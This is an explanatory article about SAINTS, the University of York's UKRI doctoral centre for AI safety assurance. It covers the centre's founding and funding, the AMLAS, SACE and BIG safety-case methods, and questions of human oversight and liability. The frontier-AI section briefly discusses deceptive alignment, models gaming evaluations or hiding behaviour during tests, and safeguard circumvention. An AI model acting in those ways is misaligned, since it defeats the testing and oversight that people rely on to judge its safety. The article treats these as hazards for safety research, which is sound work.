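# SAINTS: the University of York's doctoral centre for the safety assurance of AI

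## What SAINTS is and how it was founded

SAINTS is a centre at the University of York, in the north of England, that trains PhD researchers to work on the safety of artificial intelligence. It is funded by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public research funder, and directed by Ibrahim Habli, a professor of safety-critical systems in York's computer science department. Its first doctoral researchers started in September 2024. They work mainly in the Institute for Safe Autonomy, a £45 million facility that the university launched in February 2024 for experiments with autonomous systems on the ground, under water and in the air (University of York, 2024).

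The centre's full title is now the UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems. Its original title, "Lifelong Safety Assurance of AI-enabled Autonomous Systems", describes its work better.

A Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) is a UK programme that admits PhD researchers in yearly cohorts and teaches them together, alongside the individual projects of an ordinary PhD. At York, a lawyer and a computer scientist who start in the same September spend a good part of their first six months on the same courses.

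In an AI-enabled autonomous system, AI makes or carries out decisions with limited human control. A self-driving car is an obvious example. York's bid for the centre, which UKRI (2023) published in summary, used the example of a cancer-screening service that relies on AI.

Safety assurance means using argument and evidence to build justified confidence that such a system is acceptably safe. If the screening software scores well on a set of old scans, that is evidence, but to justify confidence in the software, someone still has to show that the patients in those scans resemble the patients the clinic will see.

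Engineers set out the result in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety case might claim that the screening service is safe enough to read routine scans at four named hospitals. The engineers would then break that claim into smaller ones, such as that the software misses no more cancers than a second radiologist would, and that staff notice when it fails. They would attach trial results or audit records to each.

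Lifelong assurance is the ambitious part of the centre's remit. Habli and his colleagues argued in the bid that AI systems change after deployment, because developers periodically retrain them or because they keep learning in use. The people around them change too. Staff who come to trust a tool give it more of the work, and drivers move from features they supervise to ones they don't. A safety case that was sound at deployment can therefore become unsound even if nobody makes a mistake.

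SAINTS's approach to AI safety owes more to safety engineering than to worries about superintelligent machines. Habli's background is in safety-critical software, where engineers typically ask whether a given system will hurt someone in a given place. In a June 2024 interview on the centre's blog, he said he hoped that billionaires and politicians would "get bored of the existential risk narrative". However, the reading that York suggests to applicants includes "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that is a standard reference among researchers who do worry about advanced AI.

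### The 2023 competition

Much of SAINTS's structure comes from the terms of a UKRI funding competition. UKRI offered up to £117 million for 10 to 15 centres and agreed to cover their full economic cost. In return, each centre had to take five yearly cohorts through a four-year doctorate, with at least 50 students in total and normally at least 10 a year. Each centre also needed a pool of roughly 20 to 40 supervisors. It had to teach assessed courses, give students some experience beyond their own projects, and train all of them in responsible innovation, which means considering the ethics and wider consequences of research while designing it.

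UKRI required every bidder to train students together as a cohort, and it particularly welcomed interdisciplinary proposals. York itself chose the subject and the unusually wide range of disciplines. Even so, York tends to present the cohort model as its own. When the first applications opened, Habli said that the centre "takes a unique approach" in which people with different backgrounds train together.

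UKRI allowed each university to lead at most two outline proposals. After panel meetings on 25 and 26 April 2023, it invited 32 proposals to the full stage, including one from York with Habli as principal investigator, supported by ten York colleagues. The York team proposed to train 60 researchers, ten more than the minimum, citing a shortage of professionals who can both design AI functions safely and keep them safe throughout a system's life. They also argued more broadly that safety is "in some sense the ground zero of trust", meaning that nobody should trust an unsafe system, whatever its other merits.

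UKRI awarded the full £117 million to 12 centres across 16 universities. This came on top of £100 million it had put into AI doctoral training in 2018. It also counted a further £110 million from partners in cash or in kind. UKRI announced the awards on the eve of the AI Safety Summit, which the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023.

The summit was about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, but Habli used the occasion to focus on present safety. In the University of York's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of AI experts established at York* (2023), dated 31 October, he asked "how safe are we from AI right now?" and answered that the UK already had methods for dealing with safety and did not need to reinvent the wheel. His answer fairly summarises the outlook he brought to the centre, but that outlook is contestable because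 it assumes that methods from older safety engineering will work for systems that learn.

UKRI announced only the total funding for the twelve centres, £117 million, and not York's share. An equal split would give each centre £9.75 million, which is a reasonable first guess for York, but the centres differ in size and training costs. *Paige Partners with University of York in AI Safety Program* (Goodpaster, 2023), a press release for a diagnostics company that had backed the bid, wrongly states that UKRI had selected York to receive the whole £117 million.

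### The change of name

York changed what SAINTS stands for within a year of the award. In June 2024, the University of York still introduced Habli on its blog as director of the centre for "Lifelong Safety Assurance of AI-enabled Autonomous Systems". By 24 September, the University of York's *Meet Dr Colin Paterson* (2024) used the name "Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems". So the change came in the summer of 2024 or very close to it, about when the first cohort arrived.

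An early version of the University of York's *SAINTS CDT*, a list of answers for applicants, mentions selection events in March 2025 and still gives the old meaning of SAINTS. The version for the next round of applications, in May and June 2025, gives the new one. Both names refer to the same centre.

The new name fits the acronym, which takes the first three letters of "intelligence". It also sounds broader, since many AI systems are not strongly autonomous, but the research programme hardly changed. York had described its two themes as the lifelong safety of "AI-AS" (AI-enabled autonomous systems) and the safety of increasingly autonomous "AI-AS". The University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)* replaces "AI-AS" with "AI" in both headings and lists the same topics beneath them.

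### The programme behind it

Habli built on an earlier York programme, the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP). In 2016 a review for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity concerned with engineering safety, concluded that the difficulty of assuring and regulating robots and autonomous systems was one of the biggest obstacles to benefiting from them. The following year the University of York announced £12 million for the AAIP to work on this problem, under the software safety engineer John McDermid. The programme officially launched on 5 July 2018, according to the University of York's *York hosts the launch of major autonomous programme* (2018).

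Over the next few years the AAIP published guidance, including the AMLAS and SACE methods, and tried out ideas with partners. In *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review*, Lloyd's Register Foundation counts 26 of these "demonstrator projects" in fields including shipping, space and healthcare. The programme also added a short professional course in 2021, and by early 2023 it was promoting a master's module on the safety assurance of autonomy and machine learning.

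According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of Safe AI experts*, the AAIP team had come to see a need for a "pipeline of PhD graduates" who could advance the methods and also work with industry, regulators and policymakers. A regulator can make little use of a method for assuring AI if it employs nobody who can judge whether a developer has applied the method properly. Habli was the AAIP's research director when York won the award, and McDermid was on the bidding team.

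In April 2024, five months before the first SAINTS cohort began, York and the Foundation launched the AAIP's successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA), with McDermid as director and Habli again as research director. The launch notice in the University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* is dated 3 April.

The funding figures are confusing. York reported £12 million for the AAIP in 2017, while Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Helping develop the new autonomous world, safely* gives £10 million. Both partners call the CfAA a £10 million partnership, yet Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* also lists a £13.9 million grant running from 2017 to 2028. That period covers both the AAIP and the CfAA, so adding the smaller figures to the £13.9 million would probably count some money twice.

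Ana MacIntosh runs operations at SAINTS and also holds a senior post at the CfAA. In the University of York's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS*, she puts the investment in autonomy safety from York initiatives she has worked on since 2017 at more than £75 million, but gives no breakdown.

SAINTS and the CfAA share several leading people, an approach to safety and some partners. Even organisations close to them do not always distinguish the two. The Foundation reported the UKRI award as one to the AAIP. DNV's *New partnership significant step towards safety assurance in Maritime Autonomy* announces a project between the Norwegian assurance company and the CfAA. It places SAINTS "within the CfAA" and promises support for two SAINTS studentships.

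The CfAA is a research centre, funded largely by a charity, that produces guidance for people who build or regulate autonomous systems. SAINTS is publicly funded, through UKRI, to educate people. The Foundation's declared contribution to SAINTS is help with contacts and with secondments to regulators and policy bodies. The distinction between the two centres matters most when crediting work, because the AAIP's guidance predates SAINTS and doctoral researchers at SAINTS cannot have contributed to the original versions.

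### Sixty researchers in five intakes

In November 2023 the University of York promised that SAINTS would take on 12 researchers a year for five years, drawn from computer science, philosophy, sociology, law and economics (*Sociology to play lead role in multidisciplinary centre for doctoral training*, 2023). York later added engineering, mathematics and health sciences to the list of fields and kept the total at 60.

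| Intake | Planned size | Four-year finish |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | about 12 | 2028 |
| September 2025 | about 12 | 2029 |
| September 2026 | about 12 | 2030 |
| September 2027 | about 12 | 2031 |
| September 2028 | about 12 | 2032 |

Those who study part-time may take eight years, so a few theses could arrive well after 2032.

On this plan about 36 people would have started by September 2026. The actual number may differ, and the University of York's later *SAINTS CDT* answers give start dates for the first two cohorts but no headcounts. Filling the places may have taken some effort. For entry in September 2025, York held selection events in March and then ran a further round, with a deadline of 19 May and a selection day on 10 June. Most likely, places were still free after March, either because too few candidates met the standard or because some turned down their offers. For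 the third intake, SAINTS CDT's *UKRI AI CDT in Safe AI Systems (SAINTS)* advertised applications from early November 2025.

### Is it the UK's first?

The University of York's *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems (SAINTS)* advertises SAINTS as the "UK's first multidisciplinary PhD programme focused solely on the safety of artificial intelligence". The university's earlier *Applications now open for PhD in Safe AI* (December 2023) made the stronger claim that it was the "first and only".

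The obvious rival is the London centre for doctoral training in Safe and Trusted AI, run by King's College London and Imperial College. It is also backed by UKRI and offers a four-year PhD. The centre welcomed its second cohort, of 11 students, in October 2020 (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, 2020) and its fifth, of 20, in October 2023 (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, 2023), two months before York wrote "only". At one cohort a year, it must have begun in 2019, five years before SAINTS.

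So the claim depends on its qualifiers. "PhD programme" excludes shorter courses, such as York's own master's module, and the many individual doctorates on AI safety, but it does not exclude the London centre.

"Solely" presumably makes that distinction, since the London centre's title includes trust as well as safety. This seems to me a weak basis for it.

In its own bid, York treated safety as the basis of trust, and it tells applicants that the programme's aim is "responsible and trustworthy AI". York therefore cannot easily disqualify another programme for focusing on trust.

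The two centres differ in what they mean by "safe". *Training the next generation of experts*, from the London centre (the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI), calls a system safe when someone can give assurance that it behaves correctly. The London centre concentrates on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge explicitly, for instance as logical rules, so that people can verify it. Correct behaviour usually means behaviour that matches a specification, but screening software could match its specification perfectly and still harm patients whom the specification didn't cover. York starts from the harm and works back to the software, the clinic and the staff. The centres disagree about how to study safety, but York has no grounds for saying that the older London centre studies something else.

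The word "multidisciplinary" is easier to defend. The London programme includes training in philosophy and ethics, according to the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *PhD programme*, but its research focuses on one family of computing techniques. SAINTS recruits people to do doctoral research in law, philosophy, sociology or the health sciences, with AI safety as the common subject. If that is what "multidisciplinary" means, York's claim is plausible. The CfAA's version, in the University of York's *UKRI AI SAINTS CDT*, omits the word and calls the centre the UK's first PhD programme "wholly dedicated to the safety of AI", which is much harder to defend.

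King's College London also bid in the 2023 competition, for a centre in Safe, Trusted and Responsible AI. Its bid reached the list of 32 but not the final twelve, so York's was the only new centre with safety in its title.

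## Keeping an AI system safe after it is deployed

Lifelong safety, the first of SAINTS's two research themes, concerns safety cases that become unsound after deployment because the AI, its users or its setting has changed. For example, if a hospital buys a new type of X-ray machine, its screening software may have to process scans unlike any that engineers tested it on.

The University of York says the theme covers design and training for changing contexts, testing for open and uncertain environments, safe retraining and continual learning, monitoring combined with "dynamic safety cases", and continuing assurance that a system is socially and ethically acceptable. The doctoral projects are new, so they build on methods from York's established staff.

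### What lifelong assurance involves

Designing for a changing context starts with finding out how people actually work. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from intensive care. Under the official procedure, nurses should have a written prescription before they give a drug, but in an emergency a doctor may tell them to give it before the prescription is written. Software that required an electronic prescription first would follow the procedure but could delay treatment.

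An open environment is one whose conditions nobody can list in advance, so engineers have to test how well a model performs as conditions get worse. In one experiment that Habli and colleagues describe, researchers gradually added haze, blur and contrast changes to images until several image classifiers failed. A different model performed best as the haze thickened, so a ranking based on clear images can be misleading. However, the experiment used a standard set of small pictures and provides little evidence about real roads.

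Retraining can reduce a hazard as well as create one. York researchers studied a system that had learned to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. It recommended large, sudden dose changes in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The researchers changed one of the model's inputs and added a training penalty for dose changes above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, with larger penalties for larger changes. After retraining, the rate fell to 8%, which is still more than twice the clinicians' rate. These rates measure how closely the system resembles clinicians, not how many patients survive.

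Monitoring an image classifier is hard because checking its output requires the correct answer, which usually isn't available in daily use. A missed cancer, for example, may be discovered only when the patient falls ill. Engineers therefore rely partly on indirect signs, such as whether incoming scans still resemble the training data.

In a dynamic safety case, engineers link claims to evidence, keep that evidence up to date through monitoring, and reassess a claim when its evidence changes. Habli and colleagues endorse the idea, but in their paper they focus on the structure of the argument and leave the mechanics of updating to other work.

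### AMLAS, for the machine-learning component

AMLAS is the oldest of the York methods here. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets it out in six stages, and engineers write one part of the safety case at the end of each.

| Stage | What engineers start from | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system, and descriptions of the system and its setting | Safety requirements for the component |
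| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable targets for the model's performance and robustness |
| 3. Data | The measurable targets | Data requirements and separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification |
| 4. Learning | Development and internal test data | A trained model, a log of design choices and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model, and data its developers have not seen | Independent test results, mathematical proofs or both |
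| 6. Deployment | The verified model, the wider system and realistic scenarios | Integration test results and a log of expected errors |

Much of the difficulty is in Stage 2, where engineers turn an ordinary idea into numbers. For example, one rule for "Identify pedestrians near the crossing" is that the box the software draws around a person must be no more than 10% larger than the smallest box that would contain them. Engineers can check that rule, but they also have to show that meeting it would keep pedestrians safe.

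In Stage 3, engineers specify how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the need for balance with a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Its reported accuracy was impressive, but 93.6% of the patients in its training data were male.

AMLAS has users outside York. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a machine-learning component for emergency braking and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence from the process. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Sculpting complex safety data*, a draft British standard for healthcare AI also refers to the method. Producing 34 documents is reasonable for a component that changes once a year, but if it changed every week, someone would have to automate much of the work.

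Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat Stage 6 whenever they deploy a new version, and to monitor the model's outputs and the assumptions behind it. But AMLAS mainly concerns models that learn from labelled examples before release and then stay fixed, so it largely leaves out continual learning, one of SAINTS's own topics. AMLAS also refers readers to other guidance for the claim that matters most to lifelong assurance, which is that the component's observed behaviour continues to meet its safety requirements.

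### SACE, for the whole system

AMLAS takes the safety requirements for the wider system as given. Engineers can use a second York method, SACE, to work them out. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) updates this method, which was first issued in 2022.

SACE has eight stages. Engineers start with a concept for the system and a definition of acceptable risk. They define the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios within it, and write a "safe operating concept", which sets out the requirements and limits that keep those scenarios under control. They then derive detailed safety requirements, justify the design, deal with possible failures, plan for operation outside the intended context, and verify the system. This produces a safety case for the whole system.

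The seventh stage, on leaving the operating context, is the most useful for lifelong assurance. Engineers have to show that the system can recognise when it is leaving that context, do so safely and minimise risk once outside it. For example, breast-screening software might have to detect a scan from an unfamiliar machine and pass it to a radiologist without interpreting it.

SACE's top-level claim is that the system is safe enough "throughout its entire operational life", but the activities it prescribes all take place before deployment. It explicitly excludes managing safety during operation, along with groups of collaborating systems and legal and ethical questions.

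Defining the operating context is also a problem. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* warns that doing so completely for an open world "could be an intractable task". If so, engineers will sometimes be unsure where the context's boundary lies, and the system can hardly be expected to recognise it either.

### The BIG argument

Habli and colleagues devised BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") in 2025 to combine the separate York methods into one safety case. The top level is an ethical argument about who benefits from the system and who bears its risks, which the next section covers. The next level is an argument about the whole system, based on SACE. The level below that contains arguments about the AI models inside the system, based on AMLAS for models with a specific purpose and on newer work for general-purpose models.

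This approach lets people trace a high-level decision down to the technical details. If a hospital decides that no patient group should bear an unfair share of missed cancers, engineers can turn that into a requirement for the service, then a target for the model, and then a rule about the training data. A lawyer or a sociologist can question the hospital's decision without understanding the rule about the data.

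Habli and colleagues offer a template that users must fill in for their own system. They use separate examples to illustrate its parts, with a robot that helps people dress illustrating the ethics, a satellite that detects wildfires illustrating the system requirements, and the sepsis model illustrating the machine learning. They say case studies of actual AI systems are urgently needed.

The University of York has promoted the work more confidently. Its launch notice was titled *Centre for Assuring Autonomy announces world-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* (2025), and it says elsewhere that the argument "enables and supports the safe deployment of frontier AI models". The paper does not show that anyone has yet used the argument for that purpose.

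Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics have found little robust evidence that safety cases of any kind work as a way of regulating safety, and that industries adopt them largely because they seem sensible. Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise, a danger that the official review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft highlighted. That danger is presumably greater for a lifelong safety case, which involves more documents than an ordinary one.

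### A retrained screening model

York's bid for SAINTS used a cancer-screening service as its example. The version below is for breast screening, and all its figures are invented.

Suppose the safety case requires the software to find at least 83% of cancers overall and at least 75% in each named patient group. The developer retrains the software, and independent engineers test both versions on the same 1,000 scans that show cancer. Of these, 100 come from women with very dense breast tissue, which makes tumours harder to see.

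| Patient group (invented figures) | Cancers | Old version finds | New version finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very dense tissue | 100 | 80 (80%) | 70 (70%) |
| All other women | 900 | 774 (86%) | 828 (92%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 854 (85.4%) | 898 (89.8%) |

The claim about overall sensitivity still holds comfortably, but the claim about each patient group fails because 70% is below the required 75%. In AMLAS, this is a failure at Stage 5, verification. The engineers had argued that the service was safe because the software met every requirement, and they can no longer argue this for the new version.

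The developer should therefore keep the old version running and check the training data. If the new training scans contained few women with very dense tissue, the fault lies in Stage 3. The developer would need to collect more of those scans, retrain the model, have it verified on fresh data and repeat the deployment stage. If the new version is already in use, the hospitals should return to the old one and ask radiologists to reread the affected group's scans.

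Holding back the update means finding 44 fewer cancers in total. The service could instead use the old version for women with very dense tissue and the new version for everyone else, which would find 908 cancers, more than either version alone. But the safety case would then need a new claim, that the service reliably sorts women by tissue density, and evidence to support it.

The numbers are also uncertain. With only 100 cancers in the smaller group, a measured 70% is compatible with a true rate of about 61% to 79%, so the new version might meet the requirement. But the developer has to show that it does, and the old version's 80% is similarly uncertain. Monitoring would not resolve this quickly, because if 8 women in every 1,000 had cancer, the hospitals would need to screen 12,500 more women with very dense tissue to see another 100 cases.

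If the safety case had contained only the overall requirement, no claim about the model's performance would have failed, and automatic updating would have recorded a better figure. The mistake would have been in Stage 2, in the claim that the requirements captured what patients needed. Habli and colleagues describe a technique that may help, in which engineers score how unusual each case is and look for features that the unusual cases share. This can reveal a vulnerable group that nobody had thought to identify.

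### Can the approach cope with frontier AI?

Everything so far depends on an operating context, and a frontier model doesn't have a fixed one. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) distinguish "downstream" from "upstream" safety. In downstream safety, the traditional kind, engineers assess a system where people will use it. For example, a humanoid robot poses different risks in a care home and in a factory. Upstream safety concerns what a general-purpose model can do anywhere, such as help someone build a bioweapon or evade human control.

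The upstream evidence looks poor by downstream standards. Traditional engineers may aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million operations, whereas attempts to get round a model's safeguards have succeeded at rates of tens of percent. McDermid and colleagues point out that nobody can say how much this matters without knowing how people will use the model.

The paper suggests that upstream researchers could give downstream engineers a list of ways in which models go wrong. Chemical engineers already do something similar when they ask what would happen if a particular flow in a plant stopped or became too great. For a self-driving car built on a frontier model, one item would be distributional shift, where the car meets conditions unlike those in its training data. Engineers would ask whether differences between French and German road signs could send it along a dangerous path.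 The CfAA has a £460,000 project on frontier models in automated driving, a field where this kind of analysis could be tried. For now, the paper calls the idea speculative and describes analysis by hand as "intractable" at the scale of general-purpose AI.

McDermid and colleagues' most useful criticism concerns the use of AI systems to check other AI systems. *Safety Cases* (2024), an influential paper on advanced AI, includes assessments by credible AI advisers as one possible argument that a model is safe. McDermid and colleagues reply that two models trained on the same data may fail in the same way at the same time, which aircraft designers have long worried about with duplicate software. This is a good reason to require different models and different data, but not to give up on automated checking.

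Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications depend on a model owned by another company, which may change it without notice. A hospital using such a model would not know to repeat Stage 6 of AMLAS after an unannounced update.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticised current practice more directly in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a paper supported by the SAINTS grant. They reviewed the literature on safety cases for frontier AI and then sketched a safety case of their own. Shaun Feakins, the first author, is based at SAINTS, but the paper gives no job titles, so it can't safely be counted as doctoral work.

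Their main complaint is that frontier developers call a finished model safe because they tested it and found nothing wrong. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that testing is only one of many steps. Their own sketch of a safety argument has the top-level claim that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They consider two hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each, they set out controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The supporting evidence comes from published research on various systems, so the sketch shows the form of an argument and does not establish that any particular model is safe.

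The complaint is stronger if a model can recognise a test, because good behaviour in the test is then weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. McDermid and colleagues raise the related worry that a model might learn to "game" its evaluation.

Evidence from development would help, but probably less than it does for an aircraft engine. Lee and colleagues observe that nobody designs a frontier model's behaviour line by line, and that developers discover many of its abilities only after training. A careful record of how they chose the data and trained the model doesn't show what the model learned.

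York papers differ on how outsiders should challenge a safety case. In 2025, McDermid and colleagues saw merit in asking an independent team to write an opposing "risk case". In 2026, Feakins and colleagues criticised the proposal, partly because the UK Ministry of Defence had considered risk cases and rejected them. Habli is an author of both papers. The earlier view seems better suited to frontier AI, where the evidence is uncertain and the company that writes the safety case also wants to release the model.

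### Habli and existential risk

In the 2024 interview, Habli hoped that people would get bored of the existential risk narrative. His published work is more measured. He and his colleagues call research on the large-scale dangers of frontier models "significant and essential", but they object that safety cases for these models have dealt almost exclusively with such dangers and have neglected the harm the models could do inside ordinary products. They also accept that some abilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are worrying in any context.

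He has a strong case about neglect. Present harms have identifiable victims, such as Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber self-driving car killed in Arizona in 2018. Engineers can investigate these cases and test whether their remedies work, which nobody can do for human extinction.

The best argument for giving existential risk special attention is that safety engineering has learned a great deal from disasters, and a field that improves this way is poorly prepared for an accident that nobody survives. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases after the Windscale fire of 1957, the offshore oil industry after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the builders of high-rise homes after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people.

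York's usual rule for deciding when a risk is low enough is also difficult to apply here. Under UK practice, the owner of a risk must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", and may stop when further reduction would cost grossly more than it gained. Feakins and colleagues recognise that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems to imply infinite severity, and suggest that the rule eases the problem. It is hard to see how, because if the possible loss is infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth an infinite amount and no cost is disproportionate. Anyone applying the rule would have to put a finite value on the catastrophe or choose a probability small enough to ignore, and York's methods do not explain how to do either.

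## Human control, responsibility and law as systems gain autonomy

SAINTS's second research theme concerns the people who work with AI systems as those systems take over more decisions. The University of York lists its topics as the design of "joint cognitive systems", safe transitions between human and AI control, effective oversight and explainability, and the preservation of human autonomy and responsibility.

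A joint cognitive system is a person and a machine that engineers treat as one unit because their combined performance is what matters. Suppose a radiologist and a screening program each miss 15% of cancers, and the clinic follows up anything either of them flags. If their errors are independent, together they miss about 2%. If the radiologist comes to accept whatever the program reports, they miss 15%, even though the software is the same.

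### Handing a car back to its driver

If a car driving itself at 70 miles an hour, the usual British motorway limit, gives its driver 10 seconds to take over, it travels about 310 metres in that time. A driver who was reading has to notice the alert, look up, find the controls, and work out the car's lane and speed and what nearby vehicles are doing. The driver also needs to know the reason for the alert, because faded lane markings and a broken sensor call for different responses. If the driver takes four seconds to look up and grip the wheel, six seconds remain to understand the situation and respond.

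Handover therefore can't deal with sudden danger. If a lorry sheds its load 60 metres ahead, the car gets there in about two seconds, so the software has to respond. Handover suits limits the software can predict, such as the end of a motorway.

Parliament took a similar view in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The Act calls the alert a "transition demand" and doesn't specify how many seconds the person has to take over. Instead, ministers must make rules to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that anyone who may legally use the car, including disabled people, can perceive the demand and has enough time to prepare and take over. The car must keep driving safely and legally in the meantime and must also cope safely if nobody takes over, so a compliant car's safety doesn't depend on a prompt human response.

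### In charge but not in control

Someone can be formally in charge of a system but have no practical way to change what happens. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) discusses how such people can become "liability sinks", because they are the easiest to sue, or "moral crumple zones", because they absorb the blame for a wider failure.

Porter and colleagues give the example of the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and was the only one to carry criminal liability, although investigators had documented serious engineering failures. They accept that the driver was negligent but object that nobody else was held responsible for the death.

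They propose that any role people have in a system should be clear, suited to its context, achievable and compatible with their other duties. A role that requires a driver to take over instantly, for example, is not achievable.

Human oversight can also fail, though less obviously, when a system only gives advice. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) examines AI Clinician, which recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for intensive-care patients with sepsis. A doctor makes the final decision, but gains little from the system if they work out the treatment independently. If a busy doctor simply accepts the recommendation, they are no longer overseeing the system.

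Explanations help only if they give the doctor grounds to disagree. AI Clinician uses 48 variables from the electronic record but not the patient's history. It might recommend more fluid when a doctor at the bedside could tell that the patient already had too much. Even a perfect explanation of how the 48 variables led to the recommendation would not reveal the missing fact. A list of what the system cannot take into account might be more useful.

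*Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) notes that under the EU's AI Act, people who oversee AI systems need suitable skills, training and authority. They also need time, because even a well-trained doctor with full authority to overrule the software is a weak safeguard if there are only a few seconds for each patient.

### From specification to responsibility

*Mind the Gaps* is the York paper that connects human control, responsibility and law. Its six authors include engineers, a hospital doctor, a lawyer and a philosopher, and they begin their argument with design.

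Designers of autonomous systems cannot write down everything they want the system to do. The world is too varied, the system is complex, and it now makes decisions that people used to make using their own judgement. For example, a car's designers may want it to obey traffic law, but a sensible driver will cross a solid white line to get round an obstacle, and a car that stops instead may be hit from behind. Burton and colleagues call the difference between what designers intend and what they specify the "semantic gap".

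Developers can train a machine learning system on examples without writing every rule, but they then have to show that it learned what they intended. Burton and colleagues describe a classifier that might give an object an 83% chance of being a pedestrian in one video frame and 26% in the next, though a person could see no difference.

On a view that goes back to Aristotle, people deserve blame for an outcome only if they had relevant control over it and could have understood what was likely to happen. A manufacturer that could not fully specify a car's behaviour may fail both conditions when the car does something unexpected. It may then not deserve blame for harm it helped to cause, and the same may be true of the owner and the passenger, a problem known as the "responsibility gap".

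Burton and colleagues suggest narrowing it at the design stage through "reflective equilibrium", a method they take from the philosopher John Rawls. A mixed team would judge borderline cases, such as the solid white line, compare those judgements with its general principles and with what is technically possible, and revise each until they fit together. This would help manufacturers better understand and control what they build. However, it can't settle cases that nobody on the team thinks of, and the semantic gap exists because there will always be such cases.

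### Does the gap exist?

The main objection to the idea of a responsibility gap is that an AI system is just another complicated technology. According to *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025), a gap would arise only if the AI had enough agency to be morally responsible itself. Otherwise, familiar rules apply, under which the designer is responsible for the design, the hospital and the doctor share responsibility for using the system, and the doctor is responsible for acting on its output.

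This is a good reply to anyone who thinks responsibility has passed to the machine, but Burton and colleagues don't hold that view. The responsibility gap they describe depends on what people could control and foresee. The familiar rules also leave the doctor with the last share of responsibility, which is how liability sinks arise.

The objection is more persuasive if it is about earlier decisions. A company that cannot predict how its product will behave usually knows this and chooses to sell it anyway. Burton and colleagues themselves say that negligent ignorance is no excuse. That leaves harm that occurs even though everyone took reasonable care, as when a well-tested drug has a rare side effect. Perhaps nobody deserves blame then, but the victim still needs compensation, so the legal gap looks more serious than the moral one.

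Porter and colleagues, four of whom also wrote *Mind the Gaps*, later distinguished several meanings of "responsible". Their example is a fictional crewless cargo ship that loses contact with its remote operator and switches to autonomous control. Salt has built up on its badly maintained cameras, the software fails to identify another vessel, and several of that vessel's crew die in the collision.

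| Kind of responsibility | Meaning | In the ship example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Contributing to the outcome | The lost connection, the dirty cameras and the software all contributed |
| Role | Having a task or duty | The owner had a duty to have the cameras inspected and maintained |
| Legal liability | Being open to punishment or a claim for compensation | A product liability claim succeeds against the ship's manufacturer |
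| Moral | Having been able to choose otherwise and foresee the result | The operator could not send the signal, but might have warned the other crew |

On this account, an AI system can have causal responsibility and tasks, but it cannot have duties or deserve blame. Porter and colleagues conclude that liability and moral responsibility must trace back to people and institutions, "unless we are to allow that responsibility can simply evaporate". This conclusion is closer to the objectors' position than *Mind the Gaps* was. It is also more a commitment than a proof, because their conditions for moral responsibility include control and foresight, and in some cases nobody may have had enough of either.

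### Compensation without a culprit

Tort is the part of civil law that lets people claim compensation from whoever wrongfully harmed them. Phillip Morgan, a co-author of both papers, specialises in it and leads the legal side of SAINTS's training, according to the University of York. He also edited a 2023 book on tort liability for accidents involving autonomous systems.

*Mind the Gaps* begins its legal argument with vicarious liability, the rule that an employer usually has to pay if an employee negligently injures someone at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The rule does not apply if a machine doing the same job causes the same injury, because a machine is not a legal person and so cannot commit a tort for which the employer would be liable. The victim must instead prove that the employer was itself at fault, which is hard if the employer followed the manufacturer's instructions.

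The victim could sue the manufacturer, but Burton and colleagues also found problems with this route under the law as it stood in 2019. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a victim need not prove negligence but must prove that the product was defective. The Act probably doesn't cover software supplied without a physical medium. A manufacturer also has a defence if the defect arose after it supplied the product, which makes claims over systems that keep learning particularly difficult. An ordinary negligence claim requires proof of fault.

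These rules can reward the more dangerous choice. Suppose a firm's employed couriers negligently injure 10 pedestrians a year, and pavement robots would injure 15. With couriers, the firm is liable to all 10, but with robots it might be liable only to the two or three whose injuries it caused through its own carelessness.

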